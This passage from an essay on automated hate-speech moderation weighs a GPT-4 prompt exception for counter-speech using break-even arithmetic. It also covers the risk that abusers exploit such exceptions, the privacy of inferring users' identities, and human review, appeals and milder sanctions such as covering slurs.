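If both errors are equally bad, Gligorić and colleagues' longest prompt pays while there are fewer than about three hateful posts per piece of counter-speech. Suppose instead that missing a hateful post is *w* times as bad as flagging a piece of counter-speech, and that there are *C* pieces of counter-speech and *H* hateful posts. With the prompt, GPT-4 flags 7.34 percentage points less of the counter-speech and catches 2.39 points less of the hate, so the prompt does more good than harm if

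7.34 × *C* > *w* × 2.39 × *H*, which means *H*/*C* < 3.07/*w*.

| How bad a missed hateful post is, relative to a wrong flag (*w*) | The prompt pays if there are fewer than this many hateful posts per piece of counter-speech |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 6.1 |
| Equally bad | 3.1 |
| Twice as bad | 1.5 |
| Five times as bad | 0.6 |
| Ten times as bad | 0.3 |

The weight *w* depends partly on what a flag does. If it deletes the post and penalises the author, a wrong flag is serious and *w* should be fairly low. If it only puts the post in a moderator's queue, a wrong flag wastes a minute of someone's time, and *w* could reasonably be ten or more.

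With the mix of replies in Albanyan and Blanco's corpus, the longer prompt would do more good than harm unless missing a hateful reply was more than 3.4 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. This figure doesn't count replies that merely agree with a hateful tweet as hate. On a whole platform, the balance could be very different. An operator could therefore use the longer prompt only for replies to posts it has already identified as hateful, where counter-speech is most common.

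Gligorić and colleagues report that GPT-4, given five examples and no other guidance, flagged 5.02% of counter-speech and caught 79.81% of hate, down from 80.00%. Those figures would put the break-even point at about 20 hateful posts per piece of counter-speech. But 79.81% is probably a typing error, because the same table gives the relative fall in detection as 1.49%, which implies 78.81%. With the corrected number, the break-even point is 3.2, close to the 2.9 for the instruction alone. All three prompts therefore lose nearly the same amount of hate detection for each percentage-point drop in flagged counter-speech, and the longest prompt lowers both rates the most.

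The rate is uncertain because it rests on the loss of only two hateful statements. The break-even point would be about 6 if the prompt had lost one, and about 1.5 if it had lost four. The calculation also leaves out ordinary harmless posts, which far outnumber either kind, so an operator should measure the prompt's effect on those too.

### Do exceptions shelter abusers?

Some people object that abusers will learn from any exception how to phrase their abuse. The measured loss of 2.39 points doesn't include this effect, because the people who wrote the hateful statements weren't trying to exploit the exception. If another 5% of hateful posts got through disguised as counter-speech, the break-even point would fall from 3.1 to about 1.0.

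This is a good reason to keep exceptions narrow and to keep measuring missed hate after introducing them. It is a weaker reason to have no exceptions, because abusers have other ways to evade a classifier, while people who report abuse often have to repeat it. A rule without an exception therefore restricts people who aren't trying to evade it more than those who are.

An operator can also use the method of *Learning from the Worst* to prepare for hate disguised as condemnation. Annotators write examples of it, and the operator adds them to the training data or the tests.

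### Context and privacy

Showing classifiers the preceding post has improved them only slightly in most experiments, but it is easy to include and usually reveals nothing private about the author. Majumdar and colleagues judged each post without its thread and call this a limitation, especially for rude replies.

Knowing which community a post appears in can help with reclaimed slurs. A forum for gay men could allow an anti-gay slur unless the post is hostile, so the operator wouldn't need to classify each author. Outsiders can still join the forum to insult its members, and membership of some forums is sensitive information. This approach also doesn't help people who joke with friends on their own pages.

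In principle, knowing whether the author belongs to the group would help most, but the biographies in the MultiPRIDE competition made little difference. A platform can either infer membership or ask the author.

Inferring users' identities is risky even when the inferences are accurate. A platform that labels its users as gay holds a list that a hacker could steal or a government could demand, including in countries that punish gay sex. European data protection law treats information revealing someone's ethnic origin or sexual orientation as a special category and generally forbids processing it without explicit consent or another specific exemption. Creating such a list just to classify occasional jokes correctly is hard to justify. Using estimates during training is less intrusive. Zhou and colleagues estimated the dialect of tweets to correct the tweets' labels, and a platform could do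 this without attaching the estimates to anyone's account.

Asking people gives them control but invites false claims. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 identical posts, knowing who belonged to the group reduced the errors from 450 to 150. Suppose the platform asks authors instead, and only half of the 500 members choose to say that they belong. Of the 400 outsiders who mean contempt, 100 falsely claim to be members. The platform trusts every claim and flags everyone else's posts:

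- It wrongly flags 225 posts by members who kept their identity private and 100 friendly posts by outsiders.
- It misses 25 contemptuous posts by members and 100 by outsiders who lied.

The total is 450, so the benefit has disappeared. And half of the errors affect members who did not want to disclose their identity, perhaps because their family or employer reads their posts.

A platform could look at the relationship between the author and the person addressed instead of trying to work out anyone's sexuality or race. If that person follows the author and replies with the same word, the exchange is probably friendly. This wouldn't help when a post is not addressed to anyone.

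### Review, appeals and milder sanctions

An operator can also send uncertain posts to human reviewers instead of letting the classifier decide. Let *p* be the probability that a post is hateful, and let the penalties be 1 for a wrong removal, *w* for a missed hateful post and *r* for a reliable human review. Removing the post has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, and leaving it up has an expected penalty of *w* × *p*. The operator should request a review whenever *r* is lower than both. With *w* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, this means reviewing every post whose probability of being hateful is between 0.2 and 0.8.

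The rule works only if the probabilities are realistic, but MiniMax was highly confident in most of its errors on *HATECHECK*. A safer rule is to send a post to a human reviewer, whatever the classifier's confidence, if the classifier would remove it and it contains a quotation or a slur that the targeted group is known to reclaim.

Reviewers are scarce, however, and time spent on doubtful slurs leaves them less time for threats. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* concludes that, in every language it studied, fully automated moderation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate. It recommends using classifiers to rank posts for human review, because they place hateful posts near the top. But in its simulation, existing numbers of moderators were too low to substantially reduce people's exposure to hate.

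Human review also fails if the moderator sees no more than the classifier did. When two birthday greetings are identical, a person who sees only the text has the same minimum error rate as the software. The reviewer needs the thread, the other images in the post and some idea of who is talking to whom.

An appeal lets users supply the missing context. They can explain that a friend had used the word first, or choose to say that they belong to the group, and the platform need not keep that information. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues for this reason that moderation needs appeals and deliberation as well as a policy in a prompt. But an appeal puts the work on the person who did nothing wrong, and by the time it succeeds the conversation is usually over. The appeals over the wampum belt and the Kenyan comment both failed at Meta. An appeal does little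 good unless a different reviewer reads the explanation and has the authority to accept it.

A milder sanction makes each mistake less costly. Take the 1,000 identical birthday greetings again, of which 700 are friendly and 300 are insults. Suppose that removing a friendly one and leaving an insult visible each do one unit of harm. Covering the slur with a notice that readers can click away does 0.1 units of harm to a friendly author and halves the harm of an insult. (All these values are invented.)

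| Action on all 1,000 posts | Harm to friendly authors | Harm from insults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Leave up | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Cover the slur | 70 | 150 | 220 |

Covering the slur does the least harm here, although it doesn't make the classifier any better at telling the greetings apart. It would be the wrong choice for a direct threat, because half the harm is still too much.

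Authors often can't tell that their posts have been demoted, so they have no reason to appeal. A visible notice at least lets them object.
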